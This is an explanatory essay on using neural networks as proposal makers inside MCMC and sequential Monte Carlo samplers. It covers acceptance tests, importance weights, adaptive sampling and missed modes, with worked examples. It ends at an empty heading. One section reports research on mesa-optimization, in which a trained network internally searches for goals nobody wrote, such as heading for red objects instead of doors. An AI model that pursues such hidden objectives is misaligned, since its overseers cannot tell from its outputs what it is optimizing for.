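# Neural networks as proposal makers inside explicit samplers: MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo as an alternative to internal iteration

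## Posterior inference and where its repeated steps can run

Posterior inference means working out how probable each possible explanation is given the evidence. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over the unknowns. Calculating it exactly takes far too long for most realistic problems, so statisticians often use samplers, which are programs that visit or collect candidate explanations so that probable ones turn up more often. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from one candidate to the next in a chain of random steps, while sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends, weights and resamples a population of partial candidates in stages. A trained neural network can instead map evidence straight to an answer. The two approaches can also be combined, with an ordinary program running the repeated steps and calling a network for suggestions. Whether those steps run in the program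 or inside the network affects accuracy, computing time and how much an outsider can check.

### A fever with two possible causes

A patient has a high fever, and we are considering only two diseases, influenza and pneumonia. Suppose that 2% of patients have influenza and 1% have pneumonia, independently of each other. Either disease alone produces the fever with probability 0.8, and a background cause produces it in 0.1% of patients. These numbers are invented. A patient with both diseases has no fever only if both diseases and the background cause all fail to produce it, which has probability 0.999 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.04. Statisticians call this rule a noisy-OR.

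Each diagnosis gets a score equal to its prior probability times the probability of a fever given that diagnosis. Its posterior probability is that score divided by the sum of all the scores.

| Diagnosis | Prior | Probability of fever | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 0.9702 | 0.0010 | 0.00097 | 3.9% |
| Influenza only | 0.0198 | 0.8002 | 0.01584 | 63.8% |
| Pneumonia only | 0.0098 | 0.8002 | 0.00784 | 31.6% |
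| Both | 0.0002 | 0.9600 | 0.00019 | 0.8% |

The column of products is the target density. It is proportional to the probability each state should have in a sampler's output, and dividing by the column's total, 0.0248, gives the probability itself. Comparing two diagnoses doesn't require the total. Two entries in the table are enough to show that influenza alone is about twice as probable as pneumonia alone.

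Exact computation fails at the total. Two yes-or-no causes give four combinations, twenty give about a million, and n give 2^n. QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of the Quick Medical Reference diagnostic system, has about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, so it has roughly 2^600 possible diagnoses, or 4 followed by 180 zeros. Negative findings add little computation, and an exact algorithm by the computer scientist David Heckerman takes time exponential only in the number of positive findings. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, which first appeared in 1999, put the practical limit at roughly 20 positive findings. The median in a standard set of difficult hospital cases was 36, and they estimated that the algorithm would take an average of 50 years on such cases with the computers of the day.

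Faster hardware does not remove the problem, since each additional positive finding can double the work. Exact and approximate inference are both NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance. Jaakkola and Jordan warned against reading too much into these results, because they concern the worst case and approximations often work well in practice.

### Paying for inference in advance

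A hospital faces thousands of similar inference problems, and starting each from scratch wastes effort. Amortized inference puts the effort into training a network once, then uses it to answer every later query in a single pass that takes little compute.

In *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks* (2013, originally from 2001), Morris tried this on an artificial model built to resemble QMR-DT. Morris used the model to draw random sets of diseases and the findings they would cause, then trained a network to recover the diseases from the findings. With enough samples, the training error is smallest when each output equals the posterior probability of its disease. Training took ten million samples for a simple version of the network and ten million more for the hidden layer of a larger one. After that, each patient needed one pass through the network, while the importance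 sampler in the comparison drew 100,000 samples per patient. The networks put good diagnoses near the top of their lists in all but one of eight test sets. Morris acknowledged that part of their lead arose because the rival methods had no information about which findings tend to go unrecorded.

Morris's networks gave one probability per disease. In the fever example, a perfectly trained network of this kind would output the correct probabilities, 65% for influenza and 32% for pneumonia. Multiplying the two as if they were independent gives a 21% chance that the patient has both diseases, when the true chance is 0.8%, and a 24% chance of neither, when the true chance is 3.9%. The usual measure of such a mismatch is the KL divergence, which is the average over states of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the approximate one, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero only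 when the two distributions agree everywhere. Here it is 0.46 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

A network can avoid this error by predicting one disease at a time, with each prediction taking the earlier ones as input, but this requires repeated calls to the network. *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (2018) uses this method on a large medical model, describes it as computationally intensive, and offers an approximation that needs only one evaluation per set of evidence.

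Fixed depth is a further limit. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and information can pass through each of them once. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats one such pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper, and depth grows only when the model writes something out and reads it back in. The test problem was to multiply a list of elements of a finite group, where the running product changes with every element. Small transformers that wrote down the running product solved every length from 8 to 128. Without this written record, accuracy collapsed once the list was too long for the layers to track.

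Some posteriors are also naturally computed step by step. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes over time and produces noisy observations, and the natural way to infer the current state is to update the estimate after each observation. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) applies the known circuit bounds to this case and concludes that fixed-depth transformers are inadequate for hidden Markov models in general.

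How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers are enough to decide whether two points are connected in a graph of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. A network with a fixed number of layers may well handle every input it receives on such a task. Graph connectivity is easy by the standards of inference, though, and these figures do not carry over to QMR-DT. The network would still use the same number of layers for every patient there, however difficult the diagnosis.

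### One pass, a recurrent network, or an outer loop

In the fever patient example, the one-pass network receives the finding, runs its layers once, and outputs the probabilities. It then stops, whether or not those probabilities are accurate.

Internal iteration adds steps inside the network. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same layers to a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and then gives an answer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a network can solve graph connectivity at any size if it repeats a block of layers a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Recurrent-depth language models rest on the same principle. For the patient, the hidden state might represent influenza as more likely after two rounds and pneumonia as a possibility too after five, or it might change in ways that can't be interpreted like this. The programmers chose the architecture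 and the training loss, and training determined what each round computes.

With an explicit outer loop, a hand-written program holds the current diagnosis in an ordinary variable, for example "influenza only". The program calls the network, which returns a proposal (a suggested next state), here "pneumonia only". The program evaluates the target density at both states, 0.01584 for influenza only and 0.00784 for pneumonia only, and applies a fixed acceptance rule to decide whether to move. Over thousands of rounds, a correct chain spends about 64% of its time on influenza alone and 32% on pneumonia alone. The loop can also carry many candidates at once, called particles, which the program weights by how well they fit.

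The loop could run without a network by proposing to add or remove one disease at random. But it would then have trouble getting from influenza alone to pneumonia alone, because the route passes through "neither" or "both", which together hold less than 5% of the probability. Each of the two likely diagnoses is a mode, a region of high probability separated from other such regions by improbable states. A network that has learned that these two diseases are rival explanations can propose swapping one for the other in a single move.

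NP-hardness applies to the sampling loop as much as to the network, so hard problems remain hard. The loop does let the user run longer on a difficult patient, but each step requires a network call and a density evaluation. The loop also requires a target density that someone can write down, while a one-pass network trained on patient records does not.

### Why the location matters for safety

AI safety researchers also care where the steps run, because a network with room for many internal steps could learn to generate candidates, compare them by a standard nobody wrote, and output the best one. The usual terms for this possibility come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for those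 that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The training algorithm is the base optimizer. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective.

Training selects for good results on the training data, and more than one mesa-objective can produce them. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and afterwards heads for red objects that are not doors. A diagnostic network could fail similarly if it searched for the diagnosis a hospital clerk would most probably enter, which in past records closely matches the patient's disease. Good test results would not show whether the network was running such a search, because an optimizer is defined here by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues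 thought recurrent networks were more likely than others to develop internal search because these networks can store intermediate results and keep computing. Their argument was theoretical, and in 2019 they did not believe existing systems had produced dangerous mesa-optimizers.

An outer loop also searches, but it scores candidates by a formula that anyone can read. This is much of its appeal for designs such as Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains data and has no goals of its own. But the formula governs only the loop, and a large enough proposal network could still search internally.

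### Where learned proposals came from

This division of labour predates deep learning. *Integrating Bottom-Up/Top-Down for Object Recognition by Data Driven Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, from 2000, used fast image-processing routines to choose a Markov chain's proposals. One was the Hough transform, which detects lines and simple shapes. Tu and Zhu (2002), in *Image Segmentation by Data-Driven Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, applied the idea to dividing an image into regions. Clustering and edge detection supplied the proposals, and the chain accepted or rejected them using a probabilistic model of the whole image. Engineers designed these routines and did not train them to match the posterior.

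In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) learned to run a model backwards, from observations to causes. They described the result as "fast, but possibly biased", so they used the learned inverses only as proposals for MCMC. In a test model with 120 variables and many near-deterministic links, a proposal could change up to 20 variables at once. With little training data, this did worse than Gibbs sampling, the standard method that redraws one variable at a time, because the chain rejected most of the large moves. With more training data, it converged faster. The learners were mostly simple, such as frequency counts and logistic regression.

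Deep networks took over this role in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016). The user writes a program that simulates the data, and a recurrent network learns to propose a value for each random choice in it. Training minimises the KL divergence from the posterior to the proposal, averaged over simulated data. This doesn't require knowing the posterior, because the average reduces to a quantity that needs only simulated pairs of causes and evidence, and the program can generate as many of these as needed. At test time the program runs many times with the network's proposals, and each run is a weighted particle. *Probabilistic Surrogate Networks for Simulators with Unbounded Randomness* (2019) stresses that the network cannot do this alone, because it depends on the running program for its inputs.

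Le and colleagues tested the method on reading Captchas. After training on about 16 million simulated examples, it read between 91% and 99.9% of simulated images, depending on which of seven styles they were in. Each image took under a tenth of a second, compared with minutes for their implementation of an earlier MCMC method. The method at first read fewer than 10% of real images from Wikipedia and Facebook because the simulated images did not resemble them closely enough. After several rounds of adjustments to the simulator's fonts and noise, the rates rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook.

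## How a sampler corrects an unreliable network

In the fever example, a fixed rule decided whether the loop moved from influenza to pneumonia. This rule lets a program use proposals from a network that is often wrong, because the more the network over-proposes a state, the less likely the rule is to accept it. The rule is called Metropolis-Hastings, after Nicholas Metropolis, who published a first version with colleagues in 1953, and W. K. Hastings, who generalised it in 1970.

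### Deriving the acceptance test

The target probability of state x is p(x), and the network proposes x' with probability q(x'|x) when the chain is at x. The program accepts the proposal with probability a(x→x'), which we need to derive. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays at x and the program counts x again in the output.

Imagine a very large number of copies of the chain whose states already follow p. In one step, the fraction of copies that move from x to x' is p(x) q(x'|x) a(x→x'). Detailed balance is the requirement that an equal fraction moves back:

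p(x) q(x'|x) a(x→x') = p(x') q(x|x') a(x'→x)

If this holds for every pair of states, each state gains as many copies from every other state as it loses to that state, so the copies still follow p after the step. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gets the same result by integrating both sides over all starting states. Rejections need no separate treatment because a copy that stays where it is doesn't change the distribution.

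Dividing through gives the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities:

a(x→x') / a(x'→x) = p(x') q(x|x') / (p(x) q(x'|x))

Many pairs of probabilities have this ratio. Halving both members of a valid pair gives another valid pair, and a chain that moves half as often. Neither can exceed 1, so the chain moves most when the larger of the two equals 1. If the right-hand side is below 1, the return move gets probability 1 and the forward move gets the ratio itself. Otherwise the forward move gets probability 1. A single formula covers both cases:

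a(x→x') = min(1, p(x') q(x|x') / (p(x) q(x'|x)))

*Physical modelling of galaxy clusters and Bayesian inference in astrophysics* (2019) notes that no larger acceptance probability is compatible with detailed balance.

The formula uses the target only in the ratio p(x')/p(x), so, as with the fever table, the program doesn't need the total that would normalize p. The other ratio, q(x|x')/q(x'|x), corrects for the network proposing a move more or less often than its reverse. The formula doesn't correct errors in the target density.

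### A network that favours the wrong state

Suppose there are three states with target probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A badly trained network proposes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the current state. Without the sampler, 80% of the network's output would be the state with the lowest target probability.

| Move | Target probability of starting state | Probability of proposal | Probability of acceptance | Flow (product) |
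|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1/56 | 0.01 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.01 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2/7 | 0.02 |

From state 3, the network proposes state 1 80% of the time, but the program accepts only one in 56 of those proposals. From state 1, the network proposes state 3 10% of the time, and the program always accepts. The probability flow between the two states is therefore 0.01 in each direction. The other pairs of states also balance, so the chain preserves the target distribution.

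The bad network makes the chain slow to change state. Once the chain follows the target distribution, the program accepts a quarter of all proposals, but most of those keep the chain in its current state. The chain changes state in only 8% of steps, and each visit to state 3 lasts 23 steps on average.

Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, showed that the acceptance rate equals 1 minus the total variation distance between proposed moves and their reversals. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the three-state example it is 0.75. They trained networks to raise the acceptance rate directly, or to raise a lower bound on it built from KL divergences. The bound has the advantage that it can be estimated from small batches of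 data, but it is useless for a very poor proposal, such as the one in the example, where it is below zero.

### Weighting candidates instead of rejecting them

Importance sampling corrects the same network without a chain. The program draws independent samples from q and weights each by p(x)/q(x). In the three-state example, the weights are 0.125, 2 and 7. A typical batch of 100 draws contains 80 of state 1, 10 of state 2 and 10 of state 3, so the total weights are 10, 20 and 70, which match the target's proportions.

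If the program has only an unnormalized target density, the average weight estimates the normalizing constant, which is the sum of that density over all states. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over repeated runs, because the probability of drawing a state, q(x), cancels the q(x) in the denominator of its weight. The Captcha reader of Le and colleagues worked this way.

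In large problems, each candidate requires many choices, so the weights of complete candidates become extremely uneven. Sequential Monte Carlo makes corrections while the candidates are still being built. Each stage t has an unnormalised target density g_t over partial candidates, and the last stage's density is the real target. With N particles, a stage runs as follows.

1. Extend: for each particle, draw its next piece from the network's proposal q_t, given the pieces chosen so far.
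2. Weight: divide g_t for the extended particle by g_(t-1) for the particle before extension, then by the proposal probability of the new piece. At the first stage, g_0 is 1.
3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again. The last stage can skip this step.

The product of each stage's average weight estimates the normalizing constant of the final target. *Divide-and-Conquer with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2014) credits the proof that this estimate is unbiased to Del Moral (2004).

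The proof that the sampler's estimate of the normalizing constant is unbiased works backwards from the last stage. A particle's expected weight at that stage is the sum of the final density over all its possible extensions, divided by its density at the previous stage, because the proposal probabilities cancel. Resampling picked that particle with a probability equal to its earlier weight divided by the sum of all earlier weights. Multiplying by the earlier stage's average weight cancels that sum, leaving a plain importance-sampling average one stage back. Repeating this step back to the first stage gives the exact constant. The proof holds for any number of particles and any quality of network, although a poor network makes the estimates vary widely.

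*Graphical model inference* (2019) extends the result to programs that resample only when the effective sample size, the number of independent samples the weighted set is equivalent to, falls below a threshold. *Reverse Diffusion Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) proves it for a sampler whose weights contain estimates of the intermediate densities. Only the estimate of the normalizing constant is unbiased. Averages over the weighted particles are biased because they are ratios of two random quantities, but this bias shrinks as N grows.

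In the fever example, suppose the sampler uses 1,000 particles and draws a value for influenza first, then one for pneumonia. The first stage's target is the prior, which gives influenza a probability of 0.02, but the network proposes influenza half the time. On average, 500 particles get influenza and a weight of 0.04 each, and 500 get no influenza and a weight of 1.96 each. The average weight is 1, so resampling leaves about 20 particles with influenza.

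The fever enters at the second stage. If the network again proposes each answer half the time, the expected result is:

| Diagnosis | Particles | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza only | 10 | 1.584 | 63.8% |
| Both | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |
| Pneumonia only | 490 | 0.016 | 31.6% |
| Neither | 490 | 0.002 | 3.9% |

The average weight is 0.0248, which equals the total of the fever table, and the shares match the exact posterior. But the 63.8% figure is based on only ten particles, because the first resampling discarded most influenza cases before the program had used the evidence for them.

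### Conditions on the network

None of this requires an accurate network. It does require some other properties, and a network can easily lack them.

The sampler has to be able to reach every state with positive target probability. Suppose the network in the three-state example proposed the states with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. A chain started in state 1 would end up spending one third of its time in state 1 and two thirds in state 2, and would never reach state 3, which holds 70% of the target probability. Detailed balance would still hold, and the output would look normal. The importance sampler would also miss state 3, and its average weight would be 0.3 instead of 1. Neklyudov and colleagues avoid the problem with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn Gaussian noise into samples. The noise has positive density everywhere, and every point in the target space corresponds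 to some value of the noise, so the network can propose any point. A program can also alternate the network's proposals with simple random moves that can reach every state.

The program must also be able to calculate the proposal densities. Importance weights require only the forward density, but the acceptance test also requires the reverse density. Many networks produce samples but provide no way to compute how probable each one was. If the program left out the q terms and compared only target probabilities, the three-state chain would converge to 47%, 12% and 41%, biased by the network's preference for state 1.

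*A Neural Network MCMC Sampler That Maximizes Proposal Entropy* (Li, Sommer and Chen, 2020) uses an invertible network to compute the densities of both a jump and its reverse. The network turns Gaussian noise into a jump z from the current point x, and the proposal is x + z. The density of the jump follows from the density of the noise and the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks volume. To get the reverse density, the program runs the network backwards to find the noise that would have produced the jump −z from the new point.

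Neklyudov and colleagues also consider generators whose density cannot be computed. They estimate the density ratio needed for the acceptance test with a second network trained to tell the generator's samples from real data, so the test is only as accurate as that network.

### Learning while sampling

Continuing to train the network on the chain's own output can also introduce errors, because a sampler that changes in response to its own path can converge to the wrong distribution even if every version of it is correct. Roberts and Rosenthal (2005), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, give a small example of this with four states in a row. For one choice of their parameters, the target probabilities are 0.01, 0.000001, 0.495 and 0.495. The program proposes a state at most one place away or at most two places away, and either setting is valid if kept fixed. But the program follows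 a seemingly sensible tuning rule, switching to the longer range after each acceptance and to the shorter one after each rejection.

The chain gets stuck when it is in state 1 with the short range. It can then propose only state 2, which the program almost always rejects, or a position off the end of the row, which the program always rejects. Each rejection keeps the range short, and the chain escapes about once in 20,000 steps. It gets stuck far more easily than it escapes, so with these numbers it spends about 95% of its time in state 1 instead of the correct 1%.

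Roberts and Rosenthal prove that a sampler that stops adapting at some point still converges, provided each fixed version of it converges. For a neural proposal, this means training first, freezing the weights, and then collecting samples. They also suggest running two chains and tuning the main one using only information from the other. Because the tuning is then independent of the main chain's position, it preserves the target distribution, although in contrived cases alternating between settings can prevent the chain from reaching some states.

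Adaptation can also continue forever if two conditions hold. The first, diminishing adaptation, is that the change in the sampler's transition probabilities from one step to the next must shrink to zero. The second, containment, is that the time the current version of the sampler would need to get close to the target, if adaptation stopped there, must not grow towards infinity. Containment holds automatically when there are finitely many states and settings, so in the four-state example it is enough to make the probability of changing the range fall to zero.

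A network's weights can take infinitely many values, so containment needs its own proof. The usual proofs confine states and parameters to a bounded region. Chotard (2026), in *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound*, objects that the guarantee is irrelevant if the sampler never reaches the bound in practice. Chotard instead requires that states and parameters stay within some bounded region with high probability, that parameter updates shrink to zero, and that the densities meet continuity conditions. Checking these requirements for a particular sampler remains hard. *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) shows that containment is not strictly necessary, but freezing the network removes the need to prove it.

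### Learned proposals for blocks of variables

In *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2017) trained networks in advance, froze them and put them inside the Metropolis-Hastings loop. They started from block Gibbs sampling, which redraws several variables together from their exact distribution given the neighbouring variables. Redrawing a block can get the sampler out of states where single-variable moves get stuck, but the exact distribution has to cover every joint setting of the block, and nine yes-or-no variables already have 512. The network replaces the exact distribution with a quick approximation.

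The network receives the current values of the neighbours and the model's local parameters, so one trained network can be reused wherever the same pattern of connections occurs, including in models absent from training. For grid-shaped models, the network has two hidden layers of 480 units and outputs a mixture of 12 distributions over the nine variables. The variables are independent within each component, but different components can represent alternative explanations. Training minimised the KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to the proposal, averaged over randomly generated models.

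In the random training grids, 5% of the probability table entries were deterministic. When 80% were deterministic, the proposals' divergences from the true conditionals looked almost the same. The sampler then ran for 1,200 seconds on each of the 180 grid networks from a 2008 inference competition, which had up to 500 variables. It beat single-variable Gibbs sampling on nearly every one. Its advantage was smaller on grids with more deterministic links, probably because a block of nine variables is too small to handle long chains of these links.

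A separate comparison with exact block Gibbs isolates the effect of approximation. The learned proposal was less accurate than the exact one after the same number of sweeps through the variables, as expected, but more accurate after the same running time because it was much faster to compute.

The second test was to cluster points without knowing the number of clusters. Wang and colleagues trained the proposal on problems with at most 8 clusters and 60 points, then applied it to larger ones by picking 8 clusters and 60 points at random for each move. On the larger problems, it outperformed a hand-designed method for splitting and merging clusters. An earlier version failed to scale because it proposed new clusters together with a new label for every point, and the acceptance rate collapsed as the number of points grew. They fixed this by summing over all possible labels in the acceptance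 test and drawing the labels afterwards.

A third experiment used the networks to mark names of people, places and organisations in 3,453 test sentences. The networks proposed tags for two, three or four neighbouring words at a time. Larger blocks took longer to settle than single-variable Gibbs but eventually gave better tags. Mixing block proposals with single-variable updates kept most of the speed of single-variable Gibbs.

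Wang and colleagues also tested their method on the 120-variable network that Stuhlmüller and colleagues had used for learned inverses. They matched the earlier method's accuracy per sweep with 10,000 training samples instead of 100,000. They did not adapt the neural networks during sampling, but suggest doing so with the acceptance rate as a reward signal. The conditions on adaptive samplers would then apply again.

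### Networks that are their own inverse

*Deep Involutive Generative Models for Neural MCMC* (Spanbauer, Freer and Mansinghka, 2020) removed the need to compute the network's output density. Its network takes the current state x and a vector v of random numbers, and returns a new state x' and a new vector v'. The network is an involution, meaning that applying it again, to (x', v'), returns (x, v).

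Because of this property, the chain would have to draw exactly v' to return from x' to x, and the density of that draw is given by h, the known distribution of the random numbers. The network must also preserve volume, since stretching would change the densities and add another factor. The acceptance probability is then min(1, p(x') h(v') / (p(x) h(v))), which does not include the density of the network's output.

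A random walk is the simplest case. It maps x to x + v and v to −v, so a second application undoes the first. For more flexibility, Spanbauer and colleagues split the input into halves a and b, choose an invertible network G, and output the inverse of G applied to b, followed by G applied to a. A second application swaps the halves back and cancels both G and its inverse. Stacking such layers symmetrically, with fixed shuffles of the coordinates between them, keeps the whole network an involution. Spanbauer and colleagues prove that large enough networks of this kind can approximate any continuous random transition into a bounded region as closely as desired.

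They tested the method on a mixture of six Gaussian peaks in two dimensions, with 30 auxiliary random numbers. The program accepted nearly 100% of proposals, compared with about 50% of the initial proposals from A-NICE-MC, an earlier neural sampler. High acceptance alone is weak evidence, because a network that proposes almost no movement also scores close to 100%. A single chain also covered all six peaks within 10 steps, which is better evidence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method that follows the slope of the target density, had not covered them all after 10,000 steps.

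Training required a second network that learned to distinguish the chain's output from true posterior samples. Such samples are easy to get for six Gaussians but usually unavailable for other problems. As an alternative, Spanbauer and colleagues mention building them up gradually from the chain itself. They also warn that their training estimate may be biased, but this would affect only the quality of the proposals, because the acceptance test would still preserve the target distribution.

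### A guarantee about the long run

The theorems guarantee that a chain meeting the conditions converges to the target as the number of steps goes to infinity. If the three-state chain starts in state 1, its probability of being in state 3 is 10% after one step, 55% after 10 and 67% after 20, and it approaches 70% without reaching it. Meeting the conditions does not determine how long a real run must be. If the network proposed state 3 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the chain would still converge to the target, but the first such proposal would take about 1,000 steps on average.

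Unbiased estimates have the same weakness. With that network, about nine in ten importance-sampling runs of 100 draws would never produce state 3, and would estimate the normalizing constant at about 0.3 when the true value is 1. Most of the remaining runs would give an estimate above 7. The average over all possible runs would still be exactly 1.

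## What a finite run costs in accuracy

In problems with many variables, even a network with only small errors can need more draws than any computer could make.

### How many weighted draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an importance sampler needs about e^L draws, where L is the KL divergence from the target p to the proposal q. L is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over states drawn from the target, so p(x)/q(x) is around e^L for a typical target state. The network proposes such states about e^L times too rarely, and a much shorter run will probably miss them.

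The result holds only if the log ratio is close to L for most target states. With e^(L+t) draws, the expected error in the average of a function f is at most

F × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ratio > L + t/2))

where F is the root-mean-square size of f and P is a probability under the target. More draws shrink the first term, but the second stays large if the log ratio often exceeds L by a wide margin. With only e^(L−t) draws, and few log ratios far below L, the estimated normalizing constant will probably come out too low.

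Suppose the target has 100 independent coordinates and the network's error is 0.1 nats in each. This is a modest error, equivalent to getting a Gaussian's mean wrong by 0.45 standard deviations. KL divergences add up over independent coordinates, so L is 10 nats and the sampler needs about e^10 draws, or 22,000. With 1,000 coordinates, L is 100 nats and the sampler needs about 3 × 10^43 draws. In the Gaussian case, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats over 100 coordinates, so the figure of 22,000 could be off by a factor of 90 either way. Over 1,000 coordinates the standard deviation is 14 nats, but the number of draws would be impractical even if L were 14 nats lower.

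Practitioners more often use the effective sample size, N/(1 + χ²), where N is the number of draws. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) justifies the formula by showing that the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N times the square of the function's largest absolute value. For the badly trained three-state network, 1 + χ² is 5.3, so 100 draws give an effective sample size of about 19.

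The formula can greatly understate the effective sample size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) puts the number of draws needed at about e^L, and 1 + χ² is never smaller than that. In the 100-coordinate Gaussian case, 1 + χ² is e^20, or 485 million. The chi-squared divergence can even be infinite when the KL divergence is finite, and the formula then gives an effective sample size of zero for any number of draws.

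Sequential Monte Carlo can avoid this exponential growth by resampling after each coordinate. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, 10,000 particles would estimate the normalizing constant with a relative standard deviation of about 15%. But this calculation assumes that each intermediate target is the final target's exact marginal distribution over the coordinates chosen so far. That is easy to arrange with independent coordinates but usually impossible otherwise. Repeated resampling also leaves the final particles sharing only a few distinct values of the earliest coordinates.

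### How long a chain takes

In 1996, Mengersen and Tweedie proved a bound for chains whose network ignores the current state. If p(x)/q(x) is at most M everywhere, the total variation distance from the target after n steps is at most (1 − 1/M)^n.

To prove this, let w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The chain moves from x to y with probability q(y) min(1, w(y)/w(x)), which is at least q(y)w(y)/M, or p(y)/M. Each step is therefore equivalent to drawing an exact sample from the target with probability 1/M and doing something else otherwise. After the first exact draw, the chain follows the target. The chance that no exact draw has happened in n steps is (1 − 1/M)^n. Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, proved that for continuous densities the worst starting point attains this bound, so no better general bound exists.

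In the three-state example, M is 7 and the bound after 20 steps is 4.6%. In larger problems M grows exponentially, like e^L. If the ratio is at most 1.1 in each of 100 independent coordinates, M can be about 14,000, and the chain needs 63,000 steps to bring the bound to 1%. With 1,000 coordinates, M can be about 10^41. A network that proposes changes to a few variables at a time avoids multiplying so many ratios, but the chain may need many moves to move far from its starting state.

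If the ratio has no upper limit, convergence is slower than any bound of this form. *Computable Convergence Rates for Subgeometrically Ergodic Markov Chains* gives an example with a uniform target between 0 and 1 and a proposal density of 3x², which vanishes at 0. Even in this one-dimensional problem, the computed bound on the distance takes 500 steps to fall below 0.1.

### Missing half the probability

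Suppose two modes each hold half the target probability. The network reproduces the shape of both exactly, but proposes the second only once in a million draws on average. A run of 10,000 draws has about a 1% chance of including any from the second mode. In the other 99% of runs, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size calculated from them is 10,000, whereas the true value, from the chi-squared divergence, is 0.04.

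If one draw lands in the second mode, its weight is a million times that of any other draw. The program then gives the second mode 99% of the probability, and the calculated effective sample size drops to about 1. This diagnostic detects the problem only after the sampler has found the missing mode.

A Metropolis-Hastings chain that starts in the first mode accepts every proposal within it but proposes the second mode only about once in a million steps. M is 500,000, so the bound after 10,000 steps is still 98%. The bound is correctly high, but calculating M requires knowing about the second mode.

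The e^L rule fails in this example. L is 6.2 nats, so by this rule 500 draws should be enough. The rule fails because the log ratio is −0.7 in one mode and 13.1 in the other, so it is never close to its average. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a chosen event. Applied to the second mode, it gives a million draws, which is about right. Again, this helps only a user who knows that the mode exists.

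Estimating the sampler's variance from its own draws is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis tried this on 100 coin tosses, with a target coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a fair proposal coin. In runs of up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was not. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's average share of the total weight, which worked well in this example. But they give a counterexample to this check, much like the missed mode, in which one of many points holds just over half of the target probability.

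Trained networks also fail in this way. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, trained normalizing flows on a mixture of eight Gaussian peaks. Flows that reached only two of the peaks missed 78–87% of the probability, but their effective sample sizes were 91–97% of the number of draws. A sampler that Xu built to reproduce exactly one peak missed 87% of the probability, but its effective sample size was about 99% of the number of draws.

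How strongly training penalises a missed mode depends on the direction of the KL divergence it minimises. Le and colleagues trained their Captcha reader to minimise the divergence from target to proposal, which is 6.2 nats for the missed mode. Xu's flows were trained to minimise the reverse divergence, which is only 0.7 nats. Training with the reverse divergence requires only samples from the network and evaluations of the target density, but the network rarely draws the samples that would reveal the error. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes this as moving the difficulty of crossing between modes from sampling to training.

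Other diagnostics need information from outside the sampler. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) describes a version of the effective sample size that detects missing modes by using draws from the target, but obtaining such draws may take a lot of computation. One can also compare the average weight with an independent estimate of the normalizing constant. In the missed-mode example, the average weight would be half the true constant in most runs. Xu proves that this comparison cannot detect a sampler that reaches every mode in the wrong proportions, an error that the ordinary effective sample size does detect.

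Xu's own check searches for peaks of the target from many starting points, estimates the probability around each from its height and curvature, and compares that with how often the network visits it. On targets with known answers, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much compute as training. Of 60 trial configurations, 16 passed a built-in reliability test, and 15 of those estimates had errors below 0.01. But if the search misses a mode, the check can miss it too. Xu proves that no method can rule out a further mode after a finite number of evaluations at finite precision.

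### Other ways to reach a mode

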